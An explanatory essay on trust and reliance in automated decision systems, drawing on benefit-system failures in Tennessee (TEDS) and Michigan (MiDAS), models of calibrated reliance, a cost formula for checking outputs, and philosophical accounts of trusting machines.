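# Trust in automated decision systems: whether machines follow their rules, and how people calibrate their reliance

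## What it means to trust an automated decision system

An automated decision system is software that makes a decision about a person or a case, or recommends one to a human who then decides. Governments use these systems to grant and stop benefits, banks use them to approve loans, and hospitals use them to rank patients by risk. The people affected can rarely inspect the software, and often the staff who work with it every day can't either. Both groups have to trust the machine or whoever built and runs it. Psychologists and engineers have studied this kind of trust since the 1980s, at first among industrial plant operators and pilots. Computer scientists, philosophers and lawyers have brought their own questions about proof, what trust is, and who is responsible for a computer's mistake.

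Michael Hill, who is disabled, had health cover through TennCare, Tennessee's version of Medicaid (the American public insurance programme for people on low incomes). In January 2019 TennCare moved his records into a new computer system, the Tennessee Eligibility Determination System (TEDS). Four months later TennCare wrote that his income was too high and his cover would end in June. Hill lived on a Social Security disability benefit, and his sister and caretaker, Kimberly Noe, had no reason to think his income had changed. He belonged to a group called Disabled Adult Children, for whom the rules ignore Social Security income, but TEDS had put him in a group for whom they ignore much less of it, and his income was over that group's limit. Noe appealed within days. TennCare corrected the category in April 2020, eleven months after the letter, according to the *Memorandum Opinion* (2024) of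 the US District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee, which held that the agency had broken federal law.

The letters gave Noe very little information about the decision. The first did not name the category that TEDS had used, and it cited a 95-page compendium of rules instead of a specific one. In a later letter, TennCare wrote that it had considered Hill for other kinds of coverage, which Noe took to include the group Hill belonged to. But that sentence was template text included in every such notice, and the court found it misleading.

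A TennCare employee also trusted the TEDS screen to be complete. In 2023 the employee looked for the marker of the same disability group in the "normal place" on the screen, did not find it, and wrongly concluded that another man, Patrick Guyton, belonged in a different category. TennCare then warned Guyton that his cover would soon end.

TennCare had hired the consulting firm Deloitte to design, build and maintain TEDS. When the move to the new system put some people in the wrong households, the agency had no way of knowing which people, and it relied on them to notice the error and appeal or apply again. But many enrollees could detect an error only from the agency's letters.

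Plenty did appeal. Between March 2019 and October 2022 TennCare received 88,604 timely appeals over terminations and renewals, and it resolved about 84% of them in the enrollee's favour without a hearing. (That isn't an error rate for TEDS. It leaves out everyone who never appealed, and some people may have won by sending in papers that the agency lacked.)

Hill is what the literature calls a decision subject, the person the system makes a decision about. The TennCare employee is an operator, someone who uses or supervises the system. *Interpretable to Whom?* (2018), a paper on machine-learning systems, argues that it makes little sense to ask whether a system is interpretable without asking to whom. The same is true of trust. An operator sees hundreds of outputs, can often override them, and sometimes learns later which were wrong. A decision subject typically sees one output, about themselves,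 and can accept or contest it.

### Deciding, advising, and two kinds of software

TEDS can determine eligibility with no human involved, often overnight. Britain's Universal Credit also calculates awards automatically, which the charity CPAG (Child Poverty Action Group) gives as part of the reason officials could process nearly a million claims in a fortnight early in the pandemic. With an advisory system, a person makes the decision. For example, software might flag a suspicious scan, and a radiologist would decide what to do about it.

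An advisory system is supposed to leave a person's judgement between its output and the decision subject, but in practice the software can remove that judgement. Australia's ombudsman examined the system that administers penalties for job seekers and found that it "constrained decision-makers from exercising their discretion", as reported in iTnews' *Job seekers had payments cancelled unlawfully by gov IT system*. Once staff had found that someone had no reasonable excuse for missing an obligation, they were supposed to decide whether to cancel the payment. Nobody had coded that step, so the decision never took place. This was partly due to misplaced trust, as people in government had wrongly assumed that the officials who drafted the law knew how the automated system worked.

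A second difference is in the software itself. TEDS is a conventional program whose makers converted TennCare's eligibility rules into an algorithm. The result is a coded rule, meaning a decision rule as written into a program. The coded rule is distinct from the policy it is meant to carry out, because somebody had to translate the policy into code and could have made mistakes.

A trained model contains no such translation. Developers give it examples, and a training procedure adjusts its numerical parameters until its outputs fit the examples. A model that predicts which claims are fraudulent learns its behaviour from past claims, and no line in it defines fraud. Its developers can still write a specification (a statement of what the system should do) and compare the model's behaviour with it, but they mostly can't find the rule by inspecting the model. With TEDS, someone with access and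 patience could, at least in principle, have traced why Hill lost his cover.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

John Lee and Katrina See's *Trust in automation* (2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent, whether a person or a machine, will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Much of the research on people and machines uses this definition. If Noe had been able to recompute her brother's eligibility herself, she would have had no uncertainty and no need for trust. Carlissa Caudill, another plaintiff, was vulnerable because she had advanced lung disease and depended on TennCare to pay for her treatment. She lost her cover for two months through TennCare's error, and avoided treatment during that time because she could not pay for it and did not believe an appeal would succeed.

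Lee and See deliberately defined trust as an attitude rather than an intention or a behaviour. The most widely used definition before theirs described trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, which is an intention, and other researchers had equated trust with the risky act itself. Lee and See borrowed a sequence from the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour when circumstances allow. In this sequence, trust is an attitude and reliance, meaning acting on the system's output, is a behaviour. They kept the two separate because many other things also affect what people do, such as their workload and their confidence in their own skill. A researcher who defines trust as using the machine cannot test whether trust is why people use it.

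Trustworthiness is a property of the system rather than an attitude towards it, and describes how far the system merits trust for a given task. *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (2025) draws the same distinction. For example, the court found that when TEDS launched, systemic errors pervaded its handling of people whose eligibility depended on Supplemental Security Income, a federal payment to poor people who are old or disabled. Most TennCare enrollees are children, pregnant women or parents, who qualify under separate income rules. TEDS could have merited a fair amount of trust in deciding their eligibility but very little in deciding Hill's.

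Any of the three can be present without the others:

- **Trust and reliance without trustworthiness.** The automated navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, and the crew did not intervene. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and then ran aground.
- **Trustworthiness without trust.** Some operators in paper mills rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit. Lee and See give this as their example of too little trust.
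- **Trust without reliance.** An operator may trust an automatic controller and fully intend to switch it on, and then not have the time.
- **Reliance without trust.** Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) trusted human experts more than AI systems but relied on the AI systems more. AI was "terrible at math", and it was also the only help on offer at two in the morning.

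The last of these is normal for benefit claimants. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) observes that people may have to rely on a system even if they don't trust it highly, and Hill had no other Medicaid agency to turn to. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) cites experimental evidence that task complexity and uncertainty affected how much people relied on AI systems, but not how much they trusted them.

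Some philosophers would object that nobody trusts a machine. On a widely accepted view, trust is reliance "plus some extra factor", a phrase of Katherine Hawley's quoted in *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026). One candidate for that factor comes from Annette Baier's distinction between disappointment and betrayal, which *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?* (2025) applies to robots. You are disappointed when a shelf collapses but betrayed when a friend lies to you. If trust requires the possibility of betrayal, people merely rely on software, as they rely on shelves. Simion and Kelp disagree. They define trustworthiness as a disposition to fulfil one's obligations, and argue that artefacts have functions with norms of their own, so a machine can meet its obligations or fail to. *Honesty and Its Limits* expresses doubt that a tool can have commitments in the required sense.

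This dispute matters little to an engineer who wants to know why a crew ignored a failing instrument, because Lee and See's definition covers the crew's attitude, whatever a philosopher would call it. It matters more to the people subject to a system's decisions. TEDS malfunctioned when it put Hill in the wrong category. TennCare also assured his sister in writing that it had looked at other coverage, and people can be held to the assurances they give. The phrase "trust in the system" usually doesn't distinguish between trusting the software to work and trusting what the people who run it say.

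### Calibration, misuse and disuse

Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Lee and See draw this as a graph, with the system's capability on the horizontal axis and the person's trust on the vertical axis. Calibrated trust lies on the diagonal, overtrust lies above it, and distrust lies below it.

Trust also varies in resolution and specificity. Resolution is how closely differences in trust match differences in capability. Someone who trusts a superb system and a mediocre one almost equally has poor resolution. Specificity is how far trust depends on the particular function and time, rather than applying to the system as a whole. A TennCare worker whose trust was highly specific would have relied on TEDS for a pregnant applicant's income but double-checked a disabled adult's category, and would have adjusted this as programmers fixed the defects.

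The corresponding terms for behaviour are older. *Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997) uses "misuse" for over-reliance on automation, which can lead to monitoring failures or biased decisions. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues, 2001) describes the opposite, "disuse", as under-use. Neither word has its everyday meaning here. Misuse involves no bad intent, so the term covers the crew of the Royal Majesty, who believed what their navigation system told them.

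For a single decision, over-reliance means accepting wrong output, under-reliance means rejecting correct output, and appropriate reliance avoids both. Calibrated trust does not guarantee appropriate reliance. Suppose a system is right in 90 cases out of 100. An operator who accepts everything over-relies ten times. An operator who knows the 90% figure and rejects ten random outputs to match it will, on average, reject nine correct outputs and catch only one error. That leaves nine cases of over-reliance and nine of under-reliance, or eighteen mistakes instead of ten. The second operator's trust in the system as a whole is perfectly calibrated, but they cannot tell which ten outputs are wrong.

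Researchers have often blurred this. Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2024), in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, found no agreed definition of appropriate trust and frequent confusion of it with appropriate reliance. The muddle goes back at least to 1994, when Bauhs and Cooke defined calibration by how users' reliance related to the system's reliability, while Lee and Moray defined it by how users' trust related to the system's capability. Bauhs and Cooke's own results show why the choice matters: information about an expert system helped users to calibrate their confidence in it, and had little effect on whether they would take its advice. (How to measure reliance properly is a problem in itself.)

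Nearly all of these terms were developed for operators, but they can be extended to decision subjects. Someone who receives a refusal and does not appeal is relying on the output. If the refusal was wrong, that is over-reliance, and the person loses the benefit. Nobody knows how many TennCare enrollees accepted wrong refusals, because the court's figures include only those who appealed.

### Three separate questions

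Asking whether an automated system deserves trust can mean asking whether its rule is good, whether the machine follows the rule, or whether people rely on the machine to the right degree. These questions have independent answers. Judging the rule requires arguments about law and policy, judging the machine requires comparing its behaviour with a specification, and judging reliance requires observing how people use the machine.

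New Zealand's benefit reviews in 2026 are a clear example of a bad rule. Under a law passed the year before, the Ministry of Social Development (MSD) began checking the circumstances of about 330,000 clients a year and suspending the assistance of those who did not respond in time. News Wire's *Ministers told Parliament no benefits were cut* (2026) notes that the government planned to use automated decision-making for parts of these reviews. The law lacked a clause to protect the Winter Energy Payment of pensioners and veterans, which nobody had intended to put at risk. MSD's *Findings of review into suspension of some payments* (2026) reports that the omission affected 16,270 people. Frontline staff and clients queried the suspensions for three months, and each time they heard that the system was working as the law required. The ministry's review later called this answer "technically correct",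 according to News Wire's *Winter energy payment error was raised inside MSD in April* (2026), but the staff and clients had been asking about the rule itself, not whether the system followed it.

Tennessee's policy entitled Hill to cover, but TEDS did not apply it. The court traced such failures to programming errors and design defects, so the computer may well have done exactly what its programmers had written. It would then have followed the rule as coded while departing from the policy. A certificate that TEDS had executed its code faithfully might have been true, but it would not have helped Hill.

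Reliance can go wrong whatever the answers to the other two questions, as it did in the paper mills. Good reliance can also compensate for a bad system. For months after its launch, TEDS failed to properly load the indicators for Hill's category and for a category that covers disabled widows and widowers. Until 2020 workers could still find this information in the underlying interface data, but they did not do so consistently.

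## When it is rational to rely on a system you cannot check

TennCare's workers could have searched the interface data for what TEDS had failed to load, but Hill's sister could not. She could have known every eligibility rule in Tennessee without knowing which ones the computer had applied to her brother. Most people who receive an automated decision must likewise accept or contest it without seeing how the system made it.

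### Why publishing the rule does not settle the matter

*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the difficulty of checking a decision with a taxpayer picked for an audit and a traveller picked for a search. If the tax agency publishes its selection rule, the taxpayer knows how the agency claims to choose people. But they still can't tell whether the rule picked them or an official did so on a whim, because the same letter would have arrived either way.

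More disclosure may not be enough to let outsiders check an agency's automated decisions. If the agency releases its source code, anyone who can read code can try to work out what the program would do, but few people can read it, and even experts often struggle to predict a program's behaviour from its text. With a trained model, the code shows only the learning method, because the decision rule came from the data. Nothing in the code shows that the agency ran it. Logs of what the program did are also hard to interpret, because other software on the same computer may have altered its behaviour, and some programs behave differently depending on the time or on which files are present. An outsider would need the inputs and the whole operating environment to learn much from the logs.

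Disclosure is not enough when the rule has a random element. An official who dislikes the winners of a lottery can rerun the program, thousands or millions of times in a few minutes, and publish a run that favours a friend. Everything disclosed would still be authentic. Disclosure can also fall short when a system keeps learning, because the system may change its rule after every decision and the published rule may be out of date before anyone reads it.

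Agencies also have decent reasons for keeping some of this secret. Knowing which entries on a return attract attention could help tax cheats avoid detection, and the records used to decide other people's cases contain their medical and financial details.

Kroll and colleagues doubt that most people could review a computer's decision even if they received everything. Automation is also meant to decide a great many cases quickly, so claimants and any experts helping them would have an enormous amount to review. Claimants who check only their own cases are unlikely to complain about a departure from the rule in their favour, and they would miss discrimination between groups, which shows up only across many cases.

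These people lack assurance of procedural regularity, which means that the system applied one announced set of rules consistently to every decision. Cryptographic methods can provide this assurance if designers build the system to support it. Otherwise, people must decide how much to rely on the system without proof that it followed its rules.

### What a check is worth

Sometimes a check is possible but costs something. Whether to make it then depends on four quantities. Let p be the system's accuracy, so that 1 − p is its error rate. Let d be the share of errors that a check catches, L the loss from an error, and c the cost of a check. Without a check, the expected loss on each case is (1 − p) × L. With a check, one pays c and still suffers the errors that the check misses, which makes c + (1 − p) × (1 − d) × L. The check is worth making when the second sum is smaller than the first, and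 this simplifies to:

(1 − p) × d × L > c

Suppose an error costs an office 1,000, and a check costs 20 in staff time and catches 80% of errors. A check then saves an average of 800 times the error rate, which exceeds its cost when the error rate is above 2.5%. At an error rate of 1%, a check saves only 8 on average, so it makes sense to accept the output unchecked. At 10%, a check saves 80 on average, so checking is worthwhile.

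Accepting output without checking it is therefore not always lazy. Whether a system is accurate enough to leave unchecked depends on what its mistakes cost. In this office, staff should check a system that is right 97% of the time but not one that is right 98% of the time. If an error cost 100 instead of 1,000, they could leave a system unchecked even if it were wrong in a fifth of cases.

The formula leaves out false alarms. If checking also led staff to reverse 1% of correct outputs, at a loss of 1,000 each, the threshold would rise from 2.5% to about 3.7%.

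A more serious assumption is that whoever decides whether to check bears the whole loss from an error. Suppose the operator bears only 50 of the 1,000, perhaps through a worse appraisal, but still spends the full 20 in time on each check. To the operator, a check is then worth 40 times the error rate, which exceeds 20 only when the error rate is above 50%. An operator who considered only their own interests would therefore accept the output of a system that was wrong 40% of the time without checking it.

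The other 950 falls on somebody else, often the decision subject. At an error rate of 10%, each skipped check saves the operator 20 and costs everyone together 80 in expected losses, a net waste of 60 per case. Better training in how the system works would not help, because this operator already knows the error rate exactly. The employer would have to raise the operator's stake or lower the operator's cost of checking. With a stake of 50, the cost would have to fall from 20 to 1 before the operator's threshold came down to 2.5%. Paid time set aside for checks might do it. (Real operators don't carry this formula around with them, and how they actually decide is a matter for experiments.)

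The same arithmetic applies to a person who has lost a benefit. Their check is an appeal, L is the value of the benefit, and d is the chance that an appeal corrects a wrong decision. Carlissa Caudill, the TennCare enrollee with lung disease, had a lot to lose but did not believe that an appeal would succeed. For someone who puts d at zero, no error rate is high enough to make an appeal worthwhile. With d at 0.1 and the other figures as before, the threshold error rate is 20%. An agency whose appeals process rarely corrects errors will therefore receive fewer appeals, and its managers may wrongly take the low number as a sign that its decisions are accurate.

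When people cannot check a system at all, they can only choose between using it and doing without it, though benefit claimants seldom have an alternative. A system that errs in 5% of cases can be well worth using if the alternative errs in 10% and costs the same.

### What a clean record establishes

The formula treats the error rate as known, but an outsider who cannot inspect a system may still be able to estimate it from past results. Suppose the system has handled n cases and all turned out to be right. If its true error rate were e, the chance of such a run would be (1 − e)ⁿ. That chance is 5% when e is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The outsider can therefore put the error rate below about 3/n with 95% confidence, since any higher rate would produce n error-free cases less than 5% of the time.

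A hundred clean cases put the error rate below about 3%, but the office above needs it below 2.5%, which would take 120. If the people compiling the record had caught only 80% of the errors, the office would need 150, since some apparently clean cases would be undetected mistakes. Costlier errors require a much longer record. If an error cost 1,000,000, the threshold would drop to 0.0025%, and the office would need 120,000 clean cases even if every error had been caught.

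A person affected by an automated decision typically has only one case. If that case is decided correctly, the result rules out only error rates above 95%, at 95% confidence. The method is therefore useful to an operator, an auditor or an agency, but it helps claimants only if somebody pools their results.

It also depends on the software and the mix of cases staying the same. After an update, the count of clean cases starts again unless someone can show that the update didn't change the relevant behaviour. The mix matters because errors cluster in particular kinds of case. Suppose people in Hill's position make up 1% of a caseload. A thousand clean cases put the overall error rate below 0.3%, but only about ten of them come from his group, which is compatible with an error rate of up to 26% for that group. The agency could truthfully quote Hill the overall figure even though he needs the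 one for his group.

Someone also has to find out which outputs were right, which researchers call ground-truth feedback. Dwork and Minow (2022), in *Distrust of Artificial Intelligence*, point out that a trained model often answers questions that have no answer yet, such as whether a student will graduate within four years. They find risk scores even more puzzling, because it is unclear what the "probability" of an event that can happen only once means. For systems like these, an error-free record may only mean that nobody has been able to check the outputs.

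### Trusting the people behind the machine

A person who cannot check a system and has no usable record of its performance needs some other reason to think it will get their case right. Philosophers disagree about what could provide that reason, and about whether the resulting attitude towards a machine is trust.

Annette Baier distinguishes trust from mere reliance by the possibility of betrayal. Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, summarises her explanation: trust involves ascribing goodwill to the other person, and betrayal is the discovery that the goodwill was missing. Onora O'Neill objected that a patient can trust a doctor's professionalism without expecting any goodwill. Katherine Hawley's account fits this case better because it requires only a commitment. On her account, trusting someone to do something means believing they have committed to doing it and relying on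 them to do it.

Software has no goodwill and, on most views, makes no commitments. If Baier or Hawley is right, people can only rely on it, and any trust must be placed in those who make and run it. *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (Durán and Pozzi 2025) attributes this position to Sutrop, who holds that talk of trust in AI is really about the people and institutions responsible for it. Bryson adds the moral argument that if the public comes to see AI as something to trust, companies will escape liability for the harm it does by blaming its "autonomy".

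In *Trust in engineering*, Nickel calls the ordinary relationship between users and engineers "linear but indirect". A driver who relies on a bridge also relies on engineers whom the driver will never meet but presumes were careful. When the Quebec Bridge collapsed in 1907 and killed dozens of workers, the public lost confidence in the consulting engineer, Theodore Cooper, and in his profession. After the more recent bridge failure in Genoa, people directed much of their distrust at the operating company and the government's oversight bodies. A modern user who tries to trust the people behind a system has many people and organizations to choose from.

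Nickel doesn't think this indirect trust in engineers explains trust in automation, for two reasons. The engineers aren't performing the task when the user relies on the system. The explanation also applies equally to a bannister and a diagnostic system, so it can't explain why people would talk of trusting one and not the other. Durán and Pozzi add that the designers of a system that learns may be unable to foresee its mistakes, which makes it hard to say what anyone was trusting them to do.

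Kroll and colleagues answer this last point well by noting that fielding a system nobody can interpret is itself a design decision. Its makers can answer for that decision even if they could not have predicted the particular error. This keeps responsibility with people, as Bryson wanted, but it helps much less with judging an output. The system's next decision may be wrong even if its developer is sincere, committed and willing to take the blame.

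Nickel concludes that trust in automation is plausible, although thinner than trust between people. A complex system represents its surroundings and draws inferences, so users judge it as correct or mistaken in ways that make no sense for a bannister. Nickel proposes two conditions for warranted trust, as hypotheses for discussion. First, the user must have positive grounds to expect adequate performance, which could be experience, the judgement of peers, or the designers' commitment to consider the user's interests. Second, if the user knew the reasons that influenced the system, they would have to accept them as relevant and strong in light of their own interests.

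The condition about reasons can fail even when a system works perfectly. Nickel imagines a recruiter who shortlists applicants with software that ignores sex, age and name to be fair. If the recruiter believes that fairness requires affirmative action, the software is working as designed, but for reasons the recruiter would reject. The condition concerns what users would think if they could see the system's reasons, so users who can't see them don't know whether it holds. Nickel responds that designers should not deceive people about the grounds for trust and may owe them the information they need to judge. That is reasonable, but users must then trust the designers to have met these duties.

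### Trust as no longer asking

Nguyen argues that we can trust things that are not agents. On this account, trusting something to do a job means having settled into not questioning whether it will. A novice climber halfway up a wall relies on the rope completely but worries about it constantly, and so does not yet trust it. An experienced climber relies on it just as much but gives it no thought. Nguyen noticed the same difference after a head-on car crash. Nguyen still had to rely on other drivers and had the same opinion of their goodwill, but could no longer stop worrying about them.

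The attitude combines a disposition to accept that the thing will work with a further disposition to turn away questions about it. Nguyen offers it as one kind of trust alongside those that Baier and Hawley describe. In *Hinge trust*, Coliva (2025) likewise argues that people can take a basic stance of trust towards objects and their environment, and that this stance comes before any justified belief.

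Critics reply that a rope cannot betray anyone, so "trust" here must be a metaphor for reliance. Nguyen answers that we build the things we trust into our own thinking and acting. When they fail, we feel betrayed, much as we do when our memory fails or our hands shake. Earthquake survivors speak of being betrayed by the ground. Trust in an object is also not always disguised trust in its manufacturer. A climber who wonders about an old rope wants to know what has happened to that particular rope, not whether its maker had good intentions.

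This is persuasive as psychology, but whether the attitude is rational is a separate question. An unquestioning attitude towards a computer can look like over-reliance. Nguyen defends it on the grounds that attention is limited, so people have to stop asking some questions to get on with anything else. The checking formula supports this up to a point. Below the threshold, the expected benefit of a check is smaller than the effort it takes, and deciding each time whether to check takes further effort.

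But Nguyen also says that an unquestioning attitude resists evidence, since a reason can count against a belief without being strong enough to reopen the question. Suppose an update raises a system's error rate from 1% to 4%, past the 2.5% threshold. Each mistake may still be too minor to shake anyone's confidence. An operator can reasonably stop questioning the system only if someone else keeps sampling its output, or if the operator samples it on a schedule, regardless of suspicion.

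Durán and Pozzi report that Ferrario and colleagues reach a similar view by a less psychological route. When a physician tests a medical system, finds it reliable and then stops monitoring it, reliance becomes what Ferrario and colleagues call simple trust. Durán and Pozzi ask why giving up the monitoring should turn reliance into anything more. That is a fair question about the word "trust", but whatever we call the result, the physician still has to decide when to stop monitoring.

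### Justified belief from a reliable process

*Grounds for Trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) is about scientists who use computer simulations with far too many steps for a human to follow. Paul Humphreys calls such a process epistemically opaque, meaning that the user does not know everything that bears on whether its result is right. If scientists had to follow every step before believing a result, they could believe hardly any simulation.

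Durán and Formanek's solution draws on the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who held that a belief is justified when it comes from a reliable process, one that tends to produce true beliefs. In Goldman's example, someone who gets a good espresso from a reliable machine is more likely to get another than someone who gets a good one by luck from an unreliable machine. The drinker doesn't need to understand how the machine works. Durán and Formanek apply this idea to computation and call it computational reliabilism. Durán has since extended it from simulations to a wider range of algorithms.

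Durán and Formanek give four sources of evidence that a computation is reliable. Scientists can verify that the program correctly solves the mathematical model and validate its results against measurements. They can build several different models and check whether they all produce the same result. They can consult the history of successful and failed uses. They can also ask experts, though Durán and Formanek consider expert knowledge rather weak on its own. The 3/n rule quantifies only the history of use, and the other sources might still justify confidence in a system with a short history.

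One objection is that the tests may be unreliable too. A simulation of housing segregation can give worthless results if its random number generator does not produce random numbers, and whoever tests the generator needs a reliable test. Under Goldman's theory, a believer does not have to trace this chain of tests. Durán and Formanek think scientists are right to trace it some way, so they require reasons for trusting each testing method, but they admit that they cannot say where the chain ends. This is a real gap, but thermometers raise the same problem, and people can still justify believing them.

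Rare but severe mistakes are harder to deal with. Durán and Pozzi imagine a cancer-diagnosis system that generally agrees with human oncologists but then declares one sick patient healthy. The system still counts as reliable under computational reliabilism, and Durán and Pozzi leave open whether physicians are entitled to go on using it as before. A defender can answer by separating belief from action. Durán and Pozzi describe a reliable algorithm as one whose outputs have scientific value "more often than not", and a system that is right 51% of the time would satisfy that. Whether to leave an output unchecked depends on how bad an error would be and how hard it is to check, and the definition includes neither. A physician may therefore be justified in believing that a scan is clear and still have good reason to order a second look. On this answer, computational reliabilism covers only when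 people may believe an output, and they also need the checking rule before they act on it.

*Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, a paper on computational reliabilism, argues that nobody with a stake in a computed result, including the public, can responsibly just assume it is correct. Scientists can meet that standard with validation studies, but a benefit claimant doesn't have such studies and would probably have to take someone's word for what they contained.

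### Contracts and institutions

The claimant's task is easier if they don't have to establish that the system is reliable in general. Jacovi and colleagues (2021) treat trust in an AI system as the expectation that it will keep a specific contract, meaning a stated commitment about its behaviour. According to Harper and Weber's (2022) summary in *Fiduciary Responsibility*, a model is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can keep that contract, and a person's trust is warranted if they have reason to anticipate accurately how the model's decisions will affect them. They need not understand how it works. This account suits a system like TEDS, which may merit trust with some groups of applicants and not with others.

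The weakness of relying on a contract is that someone has to choose it, and a system can meet one contract while breaking another. TEDS may have met a contract to execute its code while breaking a contract to apply TennCare's policy. Developers of trained models may also be tempted to choose the narrower contract. Dwork and Minow observe that developers can prove that a model resulted from applying a particular learning technique to particular training data, but such a proof does not show that the model's output is right for a person who was not in the data. A company could therefore meet a contract about training and still misjudge half its applicants.

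Defenders of the account can reply that this is a fault in the chosen contract. If an agency has to write down what it promises, a claimant or a court can see that the promise is too narrow and demand a better one. That seems right, but the claimant still depends on someone with access to establish whether the system meets the better contract.

Harper and Weber focus on the institution that runs the system. They draw on the recreancy theorem from sociology, which holds that the public trusts institutions it sees as competent and as meeting their fiduciary responsibility, here meaning that they act with integrity towards the people they serve. When the institution introduces a risky technology, people also want the technology to benefit the public.

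Harper and Weber therefore propose that an institution could keep its data and model closed to the public but should disclose how staff interpret a prediction, what they tell the person concerned, and what action they take. In their example, a bank's model predicts whether an applicant will repay a loan. A specialist considers the prediction, perhaps with information the model lacked, and explains the decision to the applicant. Harper and Weber argue that a fully automated lender that gives no explanation cannot meet its fiduciary responsibility unless it offers something else, such as documentation or an audit by trusted experts. They fault the Los Angeles Police Department for hiding even the human stages of its predictive policing from the public.

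The theorem explains what people perceive, but people can perceive integrity and competence that aren't there. TennCare did communicate with Hill's sister, but its assurance to her was template text. An institution can win trust by writing better letters without changing the computer. Harper and Weber offer a partial answer. They call openness necessary but not sufficient, and also want trusted experts to audit the institution's actions. An audit is better evidence than a letter, but Dwork and Minow warn that outside review won't build trust among people who distrust the reviewers. Claimants with a history of bad treatment may distrust most official reviewers.

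Dwork and Minow also cite the political theorist Russell Hardin, who thought that we trust people whose interests partly include our own, in particular because they want the relationship to continue. Claimants can look for such an interest without reading code, because they can often find out who pays when the system is wrong. An agency that loses little from a wrongful refusal has the same incentive as the operator who bears 50 of a loss of 1,000, so claimants have good reason to discount its assurances. They have more reason to believe an agency that must restore the benefit with compensation, because its own budget depends on finding the errors.

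## How a programmed system comes to depart from its rules

A rule changes form several times before a claimant receives a decision. Legislators write it as law, analysts turn the law into a specification, and programmers turn the specification into code. The code then runs on a particular computer with data about a particular person, and the office records the result. Any of these steps can unintentionally change the rule or the facts, so an agency looking for errors has several places to check.

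### One rule, six stages

Suppose a law grants a heating allowance of 60 for every month in which a person's income is 800 or less. In March, Ana earns 780 in wages, and her sister pays back a loan of 100. A loan repayment isn't income on any ordinary reading, so Ana should get the allowance. Each of the faults below could, on its own, cost somebody the money.

The law itself may be faulty. Perhaps the legislature meant to let disabled people earn up to 1,000 but accidentally left out the clause. A disabled man with an income of 900 then gets nothing, and inspecting the computer won't reveal why. Claimants and frontline staff will probably notice the error first, as they did with New Zealand's Winter Energy Payment, but they can't change the law.

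The law in this example doesn't define income, so the analyst who writes the specification has to. Bank data is easy to get, and the analyst defines income as everything paid into the claimant's account that month. By that definition Ana's income is 880, and the office refuses her claim. A lawyer who compared the specification with the law could catch this. The programmers probably won't, because their work matches the specification they check it against.

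A programmer might write "less than 800" in the code where the law has "800 or less". The program then gets everyone right except people with an income of exactly 800. If a common pension pays exactly 800, the error affects everyone who lives on it. A tester who tried incomes of 700 and 900 would miss the fault, but trying 800 would reveal it.

Correct code can still run on wrong data. If Ana's employer files her March wages twice, the system adds both entries and gets 1,560. Ana is best placed to notice the error if the refusal letter gives that figure. If the letter says only that her income is too high, she has to guess why, much as Michael Hill's sister did with TennCare's letters.

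The running system can also differ from the code that everyone approved. Suppose the legislature raises the limit to 850 and the programmers update the program, but one of the office's two servers never receives the update. A claimant with 820 now gets the allowance or not depending on which server handles the claim. An engineer could find this by checking the version on each server, and an analyst might spot identical cases with different results. Claimants see only their own result. (Branch managers at the British Post Office had similar trouble seeing faults in Horizon, its accounting system.)

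Finally, the office has to record the decision. If the program uses the code 1 for "granted" and the payments database uses 1 for "refused", the program decides in Ana's favor, but she is never paid. The logs of the calculation would contain no error, so an auditor would have to compare the decisions with the payments to find the fault.

Faults can also hide one another. If the bank's data omitted the sister's 100, the bad definition of income would still produce 780, and Ana would get her allowance for the wrong reason. When the bank data was later fixed, she would lose the allowance, and the office would probably blame the fix.

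### Michigan: silence as fraud

In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to detect fraud by unemployment claimants. The agency wanted the software to make as many of the decisions in the claims process as possible, according to Justia's summary of one of the lawsuits that followed, *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023).

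MiDAS cross-checked claimants' records to find people who seemed to have earned money while receiving benefits. One method spread a person's wages for a quarter evenly over all its weeks, including those in which the person had no job. Midpage's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a summary of an earlier ruling, notes that this produced many false positives. Flagged claimants received a multiple-choice questionnaire that did not explain the facts behind the suspicion.

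The software then applied what the agency called logic trees, which are branching sequences of questions with a fixed outcome at the end of each branch. Certain answers led to a finding of fraud. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan found that the trees also required a fraud finding whenever a claimant failed to respond. Agency staff had drafted the questionnaire, according to the text of the 2023 appeal ruling on FindLaw.

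The agency accused people of deliberately misleading it, but the trees checked only whether they had returned a form and which boxes they had ticked. People fail to answer letters for many reasons. Teddy Broe, whom the agency charged more than $8,000, wrote that he had never received its earlier communications. The penalty was four times the supposed overpayment. In the heating example, the office would have sent Ana a form about the 100, heard nothing, and demanded its 60 back plus a fine of 240.

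Replying to the agency did not always resolve a case quickly. The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) describes how Grant Bauserman received a demand for $19,910 in December 2014 and protested on time. The agency seized his tax refund the following June anyway. In September 2015 it reviewed the information he had submitted, concluded that he had been eligible all along, and declared its own findings "null and void".

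The agency later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings from the two years in which MiDAS had decided cases automatically. It reversed 43,928 of them, about 70%, according to the Small Business Association of Michigan's report *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned*. The agency reversed 85% of the findings in cases the computer had resolved alone and 44% in cases it had passed to an investigator. Human involvement probably helped, though the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways. It can't have helped much where the investigator was applying the same logic trees.

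Michigan's review covered only people who had not appealed, while Tennessee's figures cover only people who had. Michigan's figures are therefore not an error rate for MiDAS as a whole, but the nearly 44,000 wrong findings that had gone unchallenged are good evidence that a lack of appeals doesn't mean a lack of errors.

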